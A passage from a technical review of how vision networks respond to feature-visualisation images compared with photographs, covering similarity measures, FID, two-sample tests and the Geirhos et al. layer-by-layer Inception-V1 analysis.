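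Now compare a photograph with a pattern that consists of the shared part alone:

$$\frac{V_m}{\sqrt{V_m}\,\sqrt{V_m + V_e}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_m}{V_m+V_e}} = \sqrt{r}.$$

Because $r$ lies between 0 and 1, $\sqrt{r}$ is larger than $r$. If two photographs correlate at 0.25, the shared part correlates with each of them at 0.5. With a different-class baseline of 0.05, the shared part's normalised similarity would be (0.5 − 0.05)/(0.25 − 0.05) = 2.25. The shared part is more similar to each photograph than the photographs are to each other because it differs from a photograph only through that photograph's variation, while two photographs differ through the variation of both.

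The same happens with the ear on the 2 × 2 grid. If the ear is equally likely to be at any of the four positions, two photographs have a cosine similarity of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.25. An image with an ear at every position, (8, 8, 8, 8), has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each photograph. The repetition typical of synthesised images can therefore by itself raise their similarity to photographs above the same-class baseline when the comparison keeps every position.

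In this model, the real ceiling is $\sqrt{r}$, the highest average correlation that any pattern can have with a large set of photographs. This result is exact for the Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman. One could estimate the ceiling from data by averaging the patterns of some photographs and correlating the average with the patterns of other photographs. With $r = 0.25$, the average of ten patterns would reach 0.44. There may be no image whose pattern is exactly $m$, but an image whose pattern had the shared part and half the usual variance of individual variation would still correlate with photographs at 0.32, which is above 0.25. *Feature Accentuation* reports synthesised images that score above the same-class baseline.

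The model also shows that a score of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. A synthesised image could have a pattern made up of $m$ plus variation that no photograph produces, with the same variance $V_e$. Its correlation with photographs would again be $V_m/(V_m+V_e)$, the same-class baseline, so its normalised similarity would be 1. When $r$ is 0.25, three quarters of the variance in its pattern would come from that unnatural variation. Geirhos and colleagues say that passing their check is necessary but not sufficient for an image to be trustworthy. Low scores are more informative, because an image that reproduced the shared part of a class with little else would score high.

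### Comparing sets of images

An average of pairwise correlations does not show how varied the patterns are, so a hundred copies of one good synthesised image would score as well as a hundred different good ones. Set-level measures treat the responses to the photographs and the responses to the synthesised images as two clouds of points and compare the clouds.

**Fréchet inception distance.** Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced this distance, usually shortened to FID, to judge image generators. One runs both sets of images through Inception-v3, takes the 2,048 values that each image produces in a late layer, and computes the mean and the covariance matrix of each set. With $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$ for the photographs, and $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ for the synthesised images, the distance is

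$$\lVert \mu_p - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_p) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_s) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\sqrt{\Sigma_p \Sigma_s}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the root is a matrix square root.

For a single unit this reduces to $(\mu_p-\mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_p-\sigma_s)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If photographs give a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and synthesised images give 5 and 0.5, the distance is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Unlike the correlations, FID depends on response strength, so patterns that had the right shape but were ten times too strong would be very far from those for photographs.

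The formula uses only means and covariances, which amounts to treating each cloud as a Gaussian, so two sets can differ in other ways and still have a distance of zero. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so estimating it reliably takes many images.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* applies FID to 500 synthesised images at a time and obtains values between 231 and 346. These are much higher than the 14.6 that Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, report for the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, though the two papers use different photographs and probably different sample sizes. A more basic problem is that FID measures how Inception-v3 responds to the images, which were made for three other networks. The relevant comparison would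 apply the same formula, which works on any layer, to the network under study.

A single number does not show how two sets differ. Lee and Kim split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the space of activations. They find the way to move the photographs' activations onto those of the other set with the least total movement, then measure how much of that movement lies along each direction. In their Stable Diffusion example, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the distance. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. Synthesised images of a class probably also differ greatly from photographs along this direction, so part of their large FID may come from composition rather than unnatural features.

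**Nearest-neighbour distance.** One can measure how far each synthesised image lies from the closest photograph of its class in a chosen layer, instead of comparing two whole clouds of responses. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* calls this a plausibility score and computes it in intermediate layers of the networks it studies, so the score reflects those networks' own responses. It also works better than an average when a class contains several kinds of photograph, such as close-ups of one bird and distant views of a flock, because an image that resembles the close-ups gets a small distance however different the flocks are.

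The distance has no natural unit, so a value of 1,473 is hard to interpret without knowing how far photographs are from their own nearest neighbours. It usually depends on response strength as well. It is also biased towards prototypes, for the same reason as the correlations are. In the model above, the shared part is only about 0.71 times as far from a photograph as another photograph is. According to the paper, none of its measures is enough alone.

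**Classifier accuracy.** A more general test is to see whether a classifier can learn to tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

1. Label the members of one set 0 and those of the other, equally large set 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
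4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Work out how likely such an accuracy would be if the two sets came from the same distribution.

If the two sets of responses do not differ, the classifier's accuracy is approximately normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. With 400 examples, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is two standard deviations above chance. With 40, the standard deviation is 7.9 points, so 55% is less than one standard deviation above chance. The calculation assumes independent examples, but snapshots from a single run of activation maximisation are not independent.

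The classifier can work on pixels, like the small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, or on a layer's response patterns, which is more relevant here. Either way, its accuracy measures how reliably the sets differ, not by how much. If one unit out of 512 were always at 0 for photographs and at 0.01 for synthesised images, a suitable classifier could be right every time, but the Pearson correlations would hardly change.

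A result near 50% is not conclusive either, because a better classifier might have found a difference. A more flexible classifier usually needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) states that this makes the method unsuitable for small data sets, and that counting right and wrong answers reduces its sensitivity.

### Why CKA and similar measures do not fit

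Researchers often compare neural networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes as simple and widely used. CKA compares two representations of the same images, for instance in two networks or two layers. It does not suit the comparison here, which is between responses to two kinds of image within one representation.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$. Each row belongs to an image and each column to a unit, and row 5 of both tables must belong to the same image. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

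$$\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, rests on the same idea. One computes how similar each image is to every other image in one representation, does the same in the other, and compares the two tables of similarities. Information imbalance, which Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, use to compare vision models, takes each image's nearest neighbour in one representation and looks up how near it is in the other. That too requires the same images on both sides.

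One could get round this by pairing a photograph of each class in $X$ with a synthesised image for the same class in $Y$. CKA would then show whether the network arranges the classes alike for both kinds of image, for example whether two dog breeds are as close together for synthesised images as for photographs. This is a reasonable but different question, because CKA does not change if one reorders the units in one of the tables.

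Suppose photographs of three classes activate units A, B and C respectively, and the synthesised images for those classes activate D, E and F. No unit responds to both a photograph and a synthesised image, so the cosine similarity between the responses to any photograph and any synthesised image is 0. But the three classes are equally far apart in both sets of responses, so CKA is exactly 1.

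## The layer-by-layer comparison in Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues used normalised similarity to compare Inception-V1's responses to synthesised images and to photographs, from the first filters to the class units. Through about the first two thirds of the network, an image synthesised for a class was no more similar to photographs of that class than photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Nobody has tested more directly whether a network processes the two kinds of image alike.

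### Why they chose class units

Class units come with labelled photographs that the synthesised image ought to resemble, and channels in the middle of the network do not.

Cats have paws, so if some units in the middle of the network respond to paws, photographs of cats should tend to activate them. Photographs of different classes will also share some active units, since a cat and an airplane may both appear against a blue sky, but they will share fewer than photographs of the same class. An image that accurately shows what the "cat" unit responds to should contain typical cat features and therefore activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat.

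The team had added units to Inception-V1 so that photographs and synthesised images reached the same output by separate routes. This gave them the idea for the layer-by-layer comparison, which they used to investigate whether an unmodified network does something similar.

### Ten classes, 138 layers

The team made the images with Lucent, a software library that implements the method in *Feature Visualization*. They ran 512 steps for each image, a fifth of the number in the original method, and used the same kinds of random shifting, rescaling and rotation.

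A complete comparison was not feasible. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, and comparing each photograph with every photograph from the other classes in all 138 layers would require about 172 billion correlations, which would take roughly 1,800 years at three per second.

So they drew ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each. In ImageNet's usual numbering, the class indices they list stand for the dipper (a small bird), scorpion, echidna, wombat, king crab, white wolf, bathtub, kimono, paper towel and tobacco shop. They discarded photographs that the network misclassified, because the class unit does not respond to those as it should. Then they computed Spearman correlations for only a fraction of the remaining pairs:

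| Comparison | Possible pairs | Pairs used | Correlations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the same class | 12,250 | every 10th | 1,225 |
| Photographs of different classes | 112,500 | every 100th | 1,125 |
| Synthesised images and photographs of their class | 5,000 | every 5th | 1,000 |

These counts assume all 50 photographs per class. The network classifies 69% of the validation set correctly, so about 35 per class probably remained, which leaves roughly 550 to 700 correlations for each average. That is enough for a stable average over these ten classes, but it is weaker evidence about the other 990, because the same few images appear in many pairs and repeated runs of activation maximisation tend to produce similar images.

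The team's reason for discarding misclassified images applies to photographs, and they mention no such filter for the synthesised ones. ResNet-50 recognised only 21% of the Fourier images in *VITAL*, and Inception-V1 may also have assigned some of these hundred images to other classes. Including misclassified images would lower the measured similarity, probably most in the last layers, where the network separates the classes most clearly.

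Finally, the team normalised the averages and smoothed them over seven neighbouring layers. This window reaches only three layers to either side, so the smoothing cannot have much shifted the point where the similarity starts to rise. Neighbouring layers on the curve are not always successive stages of processing, because the filters of different sizes in an Inception module run side by side.

### Where the two kinds of image differ

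Geirhos and colleagues write on a poster summarising the paper that the images take "very different paths" through the first two thirds of the layers. Most of the 138 layers belong to the nine Inception modules, so the two-thirds point is roughly at the sixth module.

*Feature Visualization* roughly describes what units at each depth respond to: edges in the first layer, textures in the first module, patterns in the third module, parts in the fourth and fifth, and objects in the sixth and seventh. The low similarity therefore extends through the layers for textures and parts of objects, and ends about where units begin to respond to whole objects. But if the cat argument is right, a good synthesised image should already look like its class in the layers for parts.

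The cosine is much faster to compute, so the team used every pair for it and reached the same conclusion. The sampling of pairs therefore does not explain the result.

The shaded band around the published curve extends one standard deviation to each side. It shows how much the results vary, but the team point out that it does not by itself indicate statistical significance.

### The rise in the last third

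Activation maximisation would produce some of the late rise regardless of how the earlier layers responded. A class unit computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 channel averages just below it, so an image can reach a high logit only by activating channels with positive weights for that class. Correctly classified photographs also activate such channels.

Suppose 100 of the 1,024 channels have large weights for "scorpion", and these 100 are the most active channels for both a photograph of a scorpion and a synthesised one. Suppose also that the order of the channels by activation is unrelated for the two images, both within the 100 and within the other 924. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.26, even if the responses to the two images had nothing in common in any earlier layer.

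The objective does not strictly require this much agreement, since gradient ascent could reach the same logit by driving ten of the hundred channels far beyond their natural range and ignoring the rest. The objective requires almost no agreement among the class units themselves. If both images give "scorpion" the highest of 1,000 logits and the other 999 are in unrelated orders, the correlation is only 0.003. A high similarity there would mean that the network also ranks the other classes in a similar order for both images, perhaps with spiders near the top and bathtubs near the bottom. But related classes draw on many of the same channels, so some of this agreement would follow from the agreement one layer down.

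Position may also contribute to the late rise. The comparison kept every position. The first layer has 12,544 positions per channel, the last module has 49, and the class units have none. A misplaced feature therefore lowers an image's similarity greatly in the early layers but not at all in the class units. Normalisation may correct for only part of this effect.

The results from the last third of the layers are therefore weak evidence that the network processes synthesised images normally. The middle layers are more informative because the objective constrains them much less.

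### What a score of zero means

In the earliest layers, a score near zero means little, because the filters respond to edges and colours, which photographs of wolves and bathtubs both contain. Two photographs of wolves therefore produce responses hardly more alike than a photograph of a wolf and one of a bathtub do. The same-class and different-class baselines are so close that a synthesised image has almost no class resemblance to reproduce.

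Geirhos and colleagues would accept that a synthesised image differs from photographs in its low-level features, so they do not base their argument on these layers. A pencil drawing of a wolf, for example, has none of the colours of a photograph but can still be a good picture of a wolf. They do not accept the same explanation for differences in the middle of the network, where a good image of a class should activate the units for that class's typical features.

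This is a fair reply, but a score of zero in the middle layers does not quite show that those features are missing. Photographs have things in common whatever their class. The subject is usually near the middle, for example, and the edges of the picture are often plain background. A synthesised image tends to fill the whole frame with its pattern. Here is an invented layer with three channels, which respond to fur, enamel and plain background, and two positions, the middle and the edge of the picture:

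| | Fur, middle | Fur, edge | Enamel, middle | Enamel, edge | Background, middle | Background, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a wolf | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Photograph of a bathtub | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Synthesised wolf | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The photographed wolf has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the bathtub, entirely because of the background, and 0.5 with the synthesised wolf, entirely because of the fur. If all photographs of wolves look like this one, the same-class baseline is 1, and the synthesised wolf gets a normalised similarity of exactly 0, even though it activates the fur channel as strongly as any real wolf does and has nothing in common with the bathtub.

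Averaging each channel over its positions would raise the score to 0.41, since fur at the edge of the picture would no longer count as a mismatch. An even simpler remedy would be to compare the synthesised images with photographs of *other* classes as well. In the example, the synthesised wolf scores 0.5 with wolves and 0 with bathtubs, so it contains something specific to wolves. Geirhos and colleagues did not include this among their three comparisons, although it would have needed no new images.

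None of this rescues the claim that the network responds to synthesised images as it does to photographs. An image without the background that nearly every photograph has is still an unusual image, and the network's middle layers respond to it in an unusual way. What remains open is whether the middle layers fail to register the features of the class, or register them along with a great deal that is unlike a photograph. The second possibility would be much less damaging to feature visualisation. (The team did check whether unfamiliar images in general produce such low scores, using photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO.)

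The strength of the synthesised images may also explain some of the difference. The team used fully optimised images, and a very strong input can change which units respond as well as how strongly they respond. Repeating the comparison with images whose optimisation was stopped while activations were still within the natural range would show how much of the difference comes from input strength.

### Passing the test

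Geirhos and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit responds only to the grass, but its synthesised image shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass the test, but anyone looking at it would conclude that the unit responds to cows. Top-activating photographs pass almost by definition and have the same weakness.

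However, "necessary" may be too strong. If the synthesised image for this unit showed grass and no cow, it would be the better explanation because it would leave out the part that makes no difference to the unit. Optimisation is supposed to have this advantage over photographs. But the image would also be less similar to photographs of cows on grass.

The model of a class's shared part suggests how much less. In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.25 between photographs of one class and 0.05 between photographs of different classes. If the grass accounts for half of the variance that the photographs share, an image with only the grass, plus as much individual variation as any photograph has, would correlate with them at 0.13, giving a normalised similarity of about 0.4. So one should not expect a good synthesised image to reach 1, and a middling score could mean either that the image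 is unnatural or that it is selective in the right way. Scores around zero are harder to explain by selectivity, though the wolf example shows that it is possible.

### Other networks and other units

The experiment covers only class units in one network, using one method of synthesis. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ in other networks. No published study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer comparison in a different architecture, or for intermediate units in any network.

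The lack of results for intermediate units is the more serious gap, because those are the units whose role researchers want to understand. The result for class units may not apply to them. Every layer of the network can contribute to a class unit's high activation on a synthesised image, but a channel in the first module has only a few layers below it, so natural and synthesised images may diverge less there.

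*Feature Accentuation*, by a different group, comes closest to a replication. It repeated the comparison for class units, and conventional synthesised images again took a different path through the network from photographs of their class. The paper's own method starts from a photograph and penalises changes to the activations of a chosen layer. Without the penalty, the network's response to the image became less like its response to natural photographs and more like its response to conventional synthesised images. This suggests that the difference arises during optimisation and is not just left over from the random noise that the search usually starts from. But the group also used Inception-V1, so their result is better evidence that the finding is repeatable than that it holds for other networks.

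*VITAL* provides some evidence from ResNet-50, though only for the penultimate layer. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer took photographs of five dog breeds and images synthesised for the same breeds, and plotted the layer's responses with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier images for all five breeds were plotted at a single spot, away from every photograph. In the same layer, the Fréchet distance between Fourier images and photographs was 422, compared with 36 for DeepInversion, whose images fell into the clusters for their breeds.

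This looks worse than the result for Inception-V1, where the similarity recovers in the late layers. The two results are hard to compare, because Fréchet distance, unlike a correlation, depends on response strength, and distances between far-apart points on a t-SNE map are unreliable. Dog breeds are also harder to tell apart than classes as different as wolves and bathtubs. Still, if images for five breeds all fall in the same place, they probably lack the features the network uses to distinguish the breeds. That counts against the more charitable reading of the Inception-V1 result, that the class features are present and only the rest of the picture is odd.

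*CoSy* (2024), by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, reports a more favourable result for a different kind of artificial image. For each of several networks, they picked 50 classes at random and had a text-to-image model generate 50 pictures of each class from its description. The class units responded slightly more strongly to these pictures than to photographs, but the difference was small compared with its spread across classes. So being artificial is not enough to make an image provoke an abnormal activation. However, no one had optimised these pictures to activate a unit, and the comparison covered only the class units, so earlier layers could still have responded quite differently.

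## Whether distribution shift explains the difference

An image synthesised for a class unit differs from a photograph in at least three ways. It is unlike the images in the network's training set, a computer made it, and the search that produced it followed the gradients of this particular network. Any of these could explain why the middle layers of Inception-V1 respond to it so differently. If the first is the whole explanation, the low similarity is an ordinary case of distribution shift, a difference between training images and test images, and is not specific to activation maximisation.

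To separate these properties, one needs images that have some of them and lack the others:

| Kind of image | Unlike the training images | Artificial | Optimised against this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from another collection | yes | no | no |
| Pictures from an image generator | somewhat | yes | no |
| Images synthesised for another network | yes | yes | no |
| Synthesised preferred inputs | yes | yes | yes |

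Researchers have tested both the photographs and the generated pictures, but on different networks and with different measures. When they have shown a network images synthesised for another network, they have mostly recorded only the predicted class.

### Photographs from other collections

A reviewer asked Geirhos and colleagues whether synthesised images fail the layer-by-layer comparison simply because they are unfamiliar. To answer this, the team used two more sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and the accuracy of standard networks is roughly 10 to 15% lower on it. NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", contains 5,878 photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes.

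The team recomputed the same-class and different-class baselines within each collection, then used them to rescale the original similarity between synthesised images and ImageNet photographs. They reasoned that if distribution shift were responsible, the new baselines would be drastically lower and the normalised similarity of the synthesised images much higher.

Neither happened. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than synthesised images were to photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. Inception-V1 responds consistently to the NINCO objects even though it has no class unit for any of them.

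Geirhos and colleagues leave two conclusions open. Either distribution shift plays no role, or synthesised images are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because it changes the baselines but not the synthesised images. Both photographs in a NINCO pair are unfamiliar, whereas only the synthesised image is unfamiliar when it is paired with an ImageNet photograph.

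The earlier model of response patterns shows why this matters. It had a correlation of 0.25 between photographs of one class and 0.05 between photographs of different classes. Give each pattern a total variance of 4, of which 0.2 is common to all photographs, 0.8 to the class, and 3 is individual. Now suppose that every image in a new collection has an odd colour cast, which adds the same further component, with a variance of 4, to every response pattern:

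- Two images of the same class from the new collection correlate at 5/8, or 0.63.
- Two images of different classes from the new collection correlate at 4.2/8, or 0.53.
- An image from the new collection and an ordinary photograph of the same class correlate at $1/\sqrt{8 \times 4}$, or 0.18.

The colour cast has changed the network's responses a great deal, but both baselines within the collection have gone up. Photographs in a real collection surely have less in common than these do, but the example shows that high baselines within a collection do not prove that a shift is harmless.

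A closer match to the original comparison would pair each ImageNet-V2 photograph with ImageNet photographs of the same class. The team had all the images for this. NINCO would not work because it shares no classes with ImageNet. The shift in ImageNet-V2 is small, though, so a good result there would be weak evidence. Drawings or paintings of ImageNet classes would be a harder test, and would also show whether the middle layers can recognise a class in a picture whose colours and textures are wrong, as Geirhos and colleagues expect them to with a good synthesised image.

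### Telling synthesised images from photographs

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate photographs from synthesised images. It has only six convolutional layers of 16 filters each, followed by a single output, yet it recognised 99.66% of the photographs and 99.31% of the synthesised images, for an overall accuracy of 99.49%. This suggests that the two kinds of image differ considerably.

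Some of those synthesised images were easy to recognise, because the team spaced the 15 snapshots from each run logarithmically and about half came from the first few dozen steps, when the image is still close to noise. But even if all the small network's mistakes were on finished images, it would have recognised about 90% of those.

Without further training, the classifier was also right 99.19% of the time when the synthesised images came from the robust ResNet-50. Turning off the random shifting, rescaling and rotation during synthesis did not change its accuracy, even though the images looked substantially different. The traits it relies on therefore seem to come from activation maximisation in general, rather than from Inception-V1 or one choice of settings.

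The small network rarely misclassified unfamiliar photographs as synthesised images. The team had built it into a modified Inception-V1, where such an error would usually change the predicted class. The modified and original networks predicted the same class for 9,952 of 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs and 5,797 of 5,878 NINCO photographs.

This suggests that synthesised images are further from ImageNet than NINCO is. However, there may be no single scale for measuring that distance. NINCO differs from ImageNet mainly in what the pictures show, whereas synthesised images differ in texture, colour and repetition. Neither collection of photographs can be used to test the effect of those differences.

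### Generated pictures paired with photographs

Modern image generators can make pictures that look much like photographs without optimising them against the network under study. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, used such pictures to test whether artificial origin alone changes a network's responses. They trained an Inception-v3 network to recognise scenes and recorded the responses of the 64 units in its last dense layer, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

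Versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced two images for each of 793 photographs from the SUN2012 collection. The text-guided image came from a prompt that named the scene and the objects annotated in the photograph. The photo-guided image started from the photograph and kept most of its layout.

They compared the pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring sign, then checks whether the positive or the negative differences have a larger total rank than chance would explain. The effect size is the difference between the two totals divided by their sum. It is 0 if the totals are equal and 1 if every difference favours the photograph.

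The team also compared the photographs with compressed and blurred copies to see whether poor image quality could explain the results. In the table of effect sizes below, a unit is active if it reaches 80% of its highest activation on any photograph. The labelled units are the 25 or so for which the team had confirmed a concept, such as "bathtub", using pictures from the web.

| What the test compares | Text-guided | Photo-guided | JPEG | Mild blur | Medium blur |
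|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active units | 0.199 | 0.362 | −0.164 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Number of active labelled units | 0.292 | 0.418 | −0.086 | 0.045 | 0.210 |
| Activation of units whose label matches the photograph | 0.423 | 0.664 | −0.069 | 0.034 | 0.205 |
| Activation of labelled units that were active for the photograph | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.691 |
| How many units active for the photograph stay active | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

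All ten p-values for generated pictures were below 0.00001. Many of the 793 pairs tied, which reduced the sample sizes. The number of active units differed in 402 text-guided and 348 photo-guided pairs, and the number of active labelled units differed in 212 and 189, respectively. In the same order, the tests of activation used 890 and 885 comparisons for matching labels, and 244 and 249 for units active for the photograph.

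The largest effects, in the bottom two rows, are the least trustworthy, because the team chose the units by their response to the photograph. Selecting this way can create an apparent effect through regression to the mean. Suppose a bathtub adds 2 to the activation of a "bathtub" unit, and details such as the angle and the lighting add either 0 or 4, with equal chance. Photographs and generated pictures then both average 4. But if one keeps only the pairs in which the photograph drove the unit to 6, the generated pictures in those pairs still average 4 and appear to suppress the unit. If one chose the pairs by the generated picture instead, the photographs would appear to suppress it.

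Another problem is that the effect size in the bottom row would be 1 for any images. The row compares the number of units active for the photograph with the number of those units that are also active for its partner. The second number can never be higher, so every difference favours the photograph. JPEG compression at quality 70 also gave an effect size of 1, with a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-32}$.

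The averages behind that row are more useful. A photograph had 0.80 active units on average. Of these, 0.48 stayed active after compression, 0.16 in the photo-guided partner and 0.06 in the text-guided one. This is a steep drop, but many of the units would also be inactive for a second photograph of a similar bathroom, and the experiment did not include one.

The top three rows do not select units in this way. The threshold for an active unit does come from the photographs, but this probably matters little because compressed copies did not score lower on it. Here, compression and mild blur caused no significant drop, but generated pictures did. The effect is therefore real, though much smaller than the bottom rows suggest.

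Medium blur reduced the number of active units about as much as text-guided generation did. Sen Sarma and colleagues argue that generation has the stronger effect because its p-values are smaller. But p-values also depend on the number of untied pairs, which was 402 for text-guided generation and 302 for medium blur. Their argument is stronger for units with matching labels, where the effect of generation was at least twice that of blur. Some of the remaining effect may come from content, since a generator can leave out an object in the prompt or draw it badly. The team also noticed visible distortions in the photo-guided pictures, especially when the original photograph was low-resolution.

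A repeat of the experiment used a ResNet50V2 network, 1,370 photographs from the ADE20K collection, and a second generator, FLUX.1. All the tests were significant again, but now the photo-guided pictures had the weaker effect. For the number of active units, the effect was 0.115 with Stable Diffusion and 0.252 with FLUX.1, compared with 0.333 and 0.435 for text-guided pictures. This would be expected if changes in content and layout matter more than artificial origin.

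The effect is also mostly in the wrong direction to explain why synthesised preferred inputs activate units so strongly, since generated pictures usually activated units less than photographs did. *CoSy* found the opposite for class units, which responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures. Artificial origin may raise or lower activations a little, but it is unlikely to produce a tenfold increase.

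Conclusions about response patterns are harder to draw, because the experiment covered a single late layer and measured how strongly units responded, not how similar the patterns were. Repeating the layer-by-layer comparison with such generated pictures instead of synthesised images would directly test whether distribution shift explains the difference in patterns.

### White noise as a further baseline

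Activation maximisation usually starts from noise, and the finished image may still contain some of it. Noise is unlike any training image, but nobody has optimised it to activate anything, so it is useful for two comparisons. Comparing responses to noise and to photographs shows how similar responses can be when one of the images has no content. Comparing responses to noise and to synthesised images shows how far optimisation has moved the network's response from its starting point.

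Networks can respond consistently to different noise images. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. They gave each network eight different noise images and measured what share of the response recurred from one to the next. In the last block of the network, this share was 0.22 for the DINO family of models, 0.76 for its successor DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3, which therefore responds in almost the same way to any noise image.

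In one DINOv3 model, 2% of the layer's directions make up this recurring response, and they account for 65% of the variance in the layer's responses to photographs. Some of the agreement between two unrelated images in such a network may therefore come from the network itself. Lin and colleagues studied only transformers, but a convolutional network could show a similar effect if some of its channels respond strongly to almost any input. Comparing against a noise baseline would show how much this effect contributes to the different-class baseline.

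The count also depends on the kind of noise. In one DINOv2 model, the team found 62 such directions with white noise and 119 with pink noise, in which coarse waves are stronger than fine ones. Pink noise would be the better baseline for the images in the Inception-V1 comparison, because a search with the usual Fourier parameterisation starts from something closer to it.

### Images synthesised for another network

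The control that would isolate optimisation against a particular network needs two networks, A and B, that have learned the same classes:

1. Synthesise images for ten classes on A, and for the same ten classes on B.
2. Show both sets of images to A.
3. Compute each set's normalised similarity to photographs in every layer of A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with B.

Both sets of images are unfamiliar and artificial and come from the same procedure, but only one was made using A's gradients. If the middle layers of A respond equally abnormally to both sets, their appearance is enough to explain the difference. If the images from B score clearly higher in A, the search has exploited something specific to the network it ran on.

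No published study appears to have done this for response patterns. The nearest results concern the predicted class. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) synthesised images on ResNet-50 and fed them to four other networks. They made the images with their own method, DeepInversion, and with a simpler one, DeepDream, which limits only the pixel values and the differences between neighbouring pixels.

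| Network | DeepInversion images recognised | DeepDream images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used for synthesis) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

Photographs transfer much better than the DeepDream images. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly and ResNet-18 classifies 69.8%. Even if their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, ResNet-18 would correctly classify about 60% of the photographs that ResNet-50 gets right. For DeepDream images, the figure is 28%. So these images depend heavily on the network that produced them. The DeepInversion results show that optimisation need not have this effect, at least on the predicted class.

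*Plug-In Inversion* (2022), which relies on random changes to the image during synthesis, also produced images that transfer better than DeepDream's in most cases. In one of the paper's comparisons, though, a few networks recognised the DeepDream images much more often, and the average recognition rate over all networks was about the same for both methods.

Unusually high activation is probably not the only reason for poor transfer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied images optimised to produce the same response in a chosen layer as a given natural stimulus, which keeps activations in that layer at natural levels. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people often cannot recognise such images when they are matched at a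 late layer, and the images people fail to recognise tend to be unrecognisable to other networks too. Images optimised to match several networks at once were easier to recognise, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that the others respond to.

The choice of network B would affect the result. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved regular patterns that one network assigned to ImageNet classes, then showed them to a second network. Two networks with the AlexNet architecture, trained the same way from different random weights, gave the same top class to 64% of the patterns. The top classes from AlexNet and GoogLeNet matched for 21% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet and 17% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%.

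Networks trained on the same photographs evidently share some of the features that these searches exploit. An image from B could produce an abnormal response in A because the two networks share a weakness, and the control would wrongly suggest that the image's appearance was the cause. To guard against this, one could use a series of networks that differ more and more from A, first a copy trained from new random weights, then a network with a different architecture, then one trained on different photographs. If images from the more distant networks scored higher in A, that would be evidence of shared weaknesses.

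## Whether the same response arises by the same route

A unit's route for an image consists of the earlier units and connections that cause its response. An earlier unit is part of the route only if changing its activation would change that response. Many other units are active at the same time without affecting the response, for instance because the weights linking them to the unit are zero. Path similarity counts all active units equally, whether or not they affect the response, so it measures correlated activity rather than routes.

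In a real network, nearly every earlier unit has some small effect on the target, so defining a route requires a cut-off. For example, the route could be defined as the smallest set of units that preserves 90% of the response.

### Two networks where pattern and route disagree

In the adding network, a target unit T outputs P + Q, much as unit U added the outputs of A and B. Four other units in the same layer, R, S, X and Y, are not connected to T.

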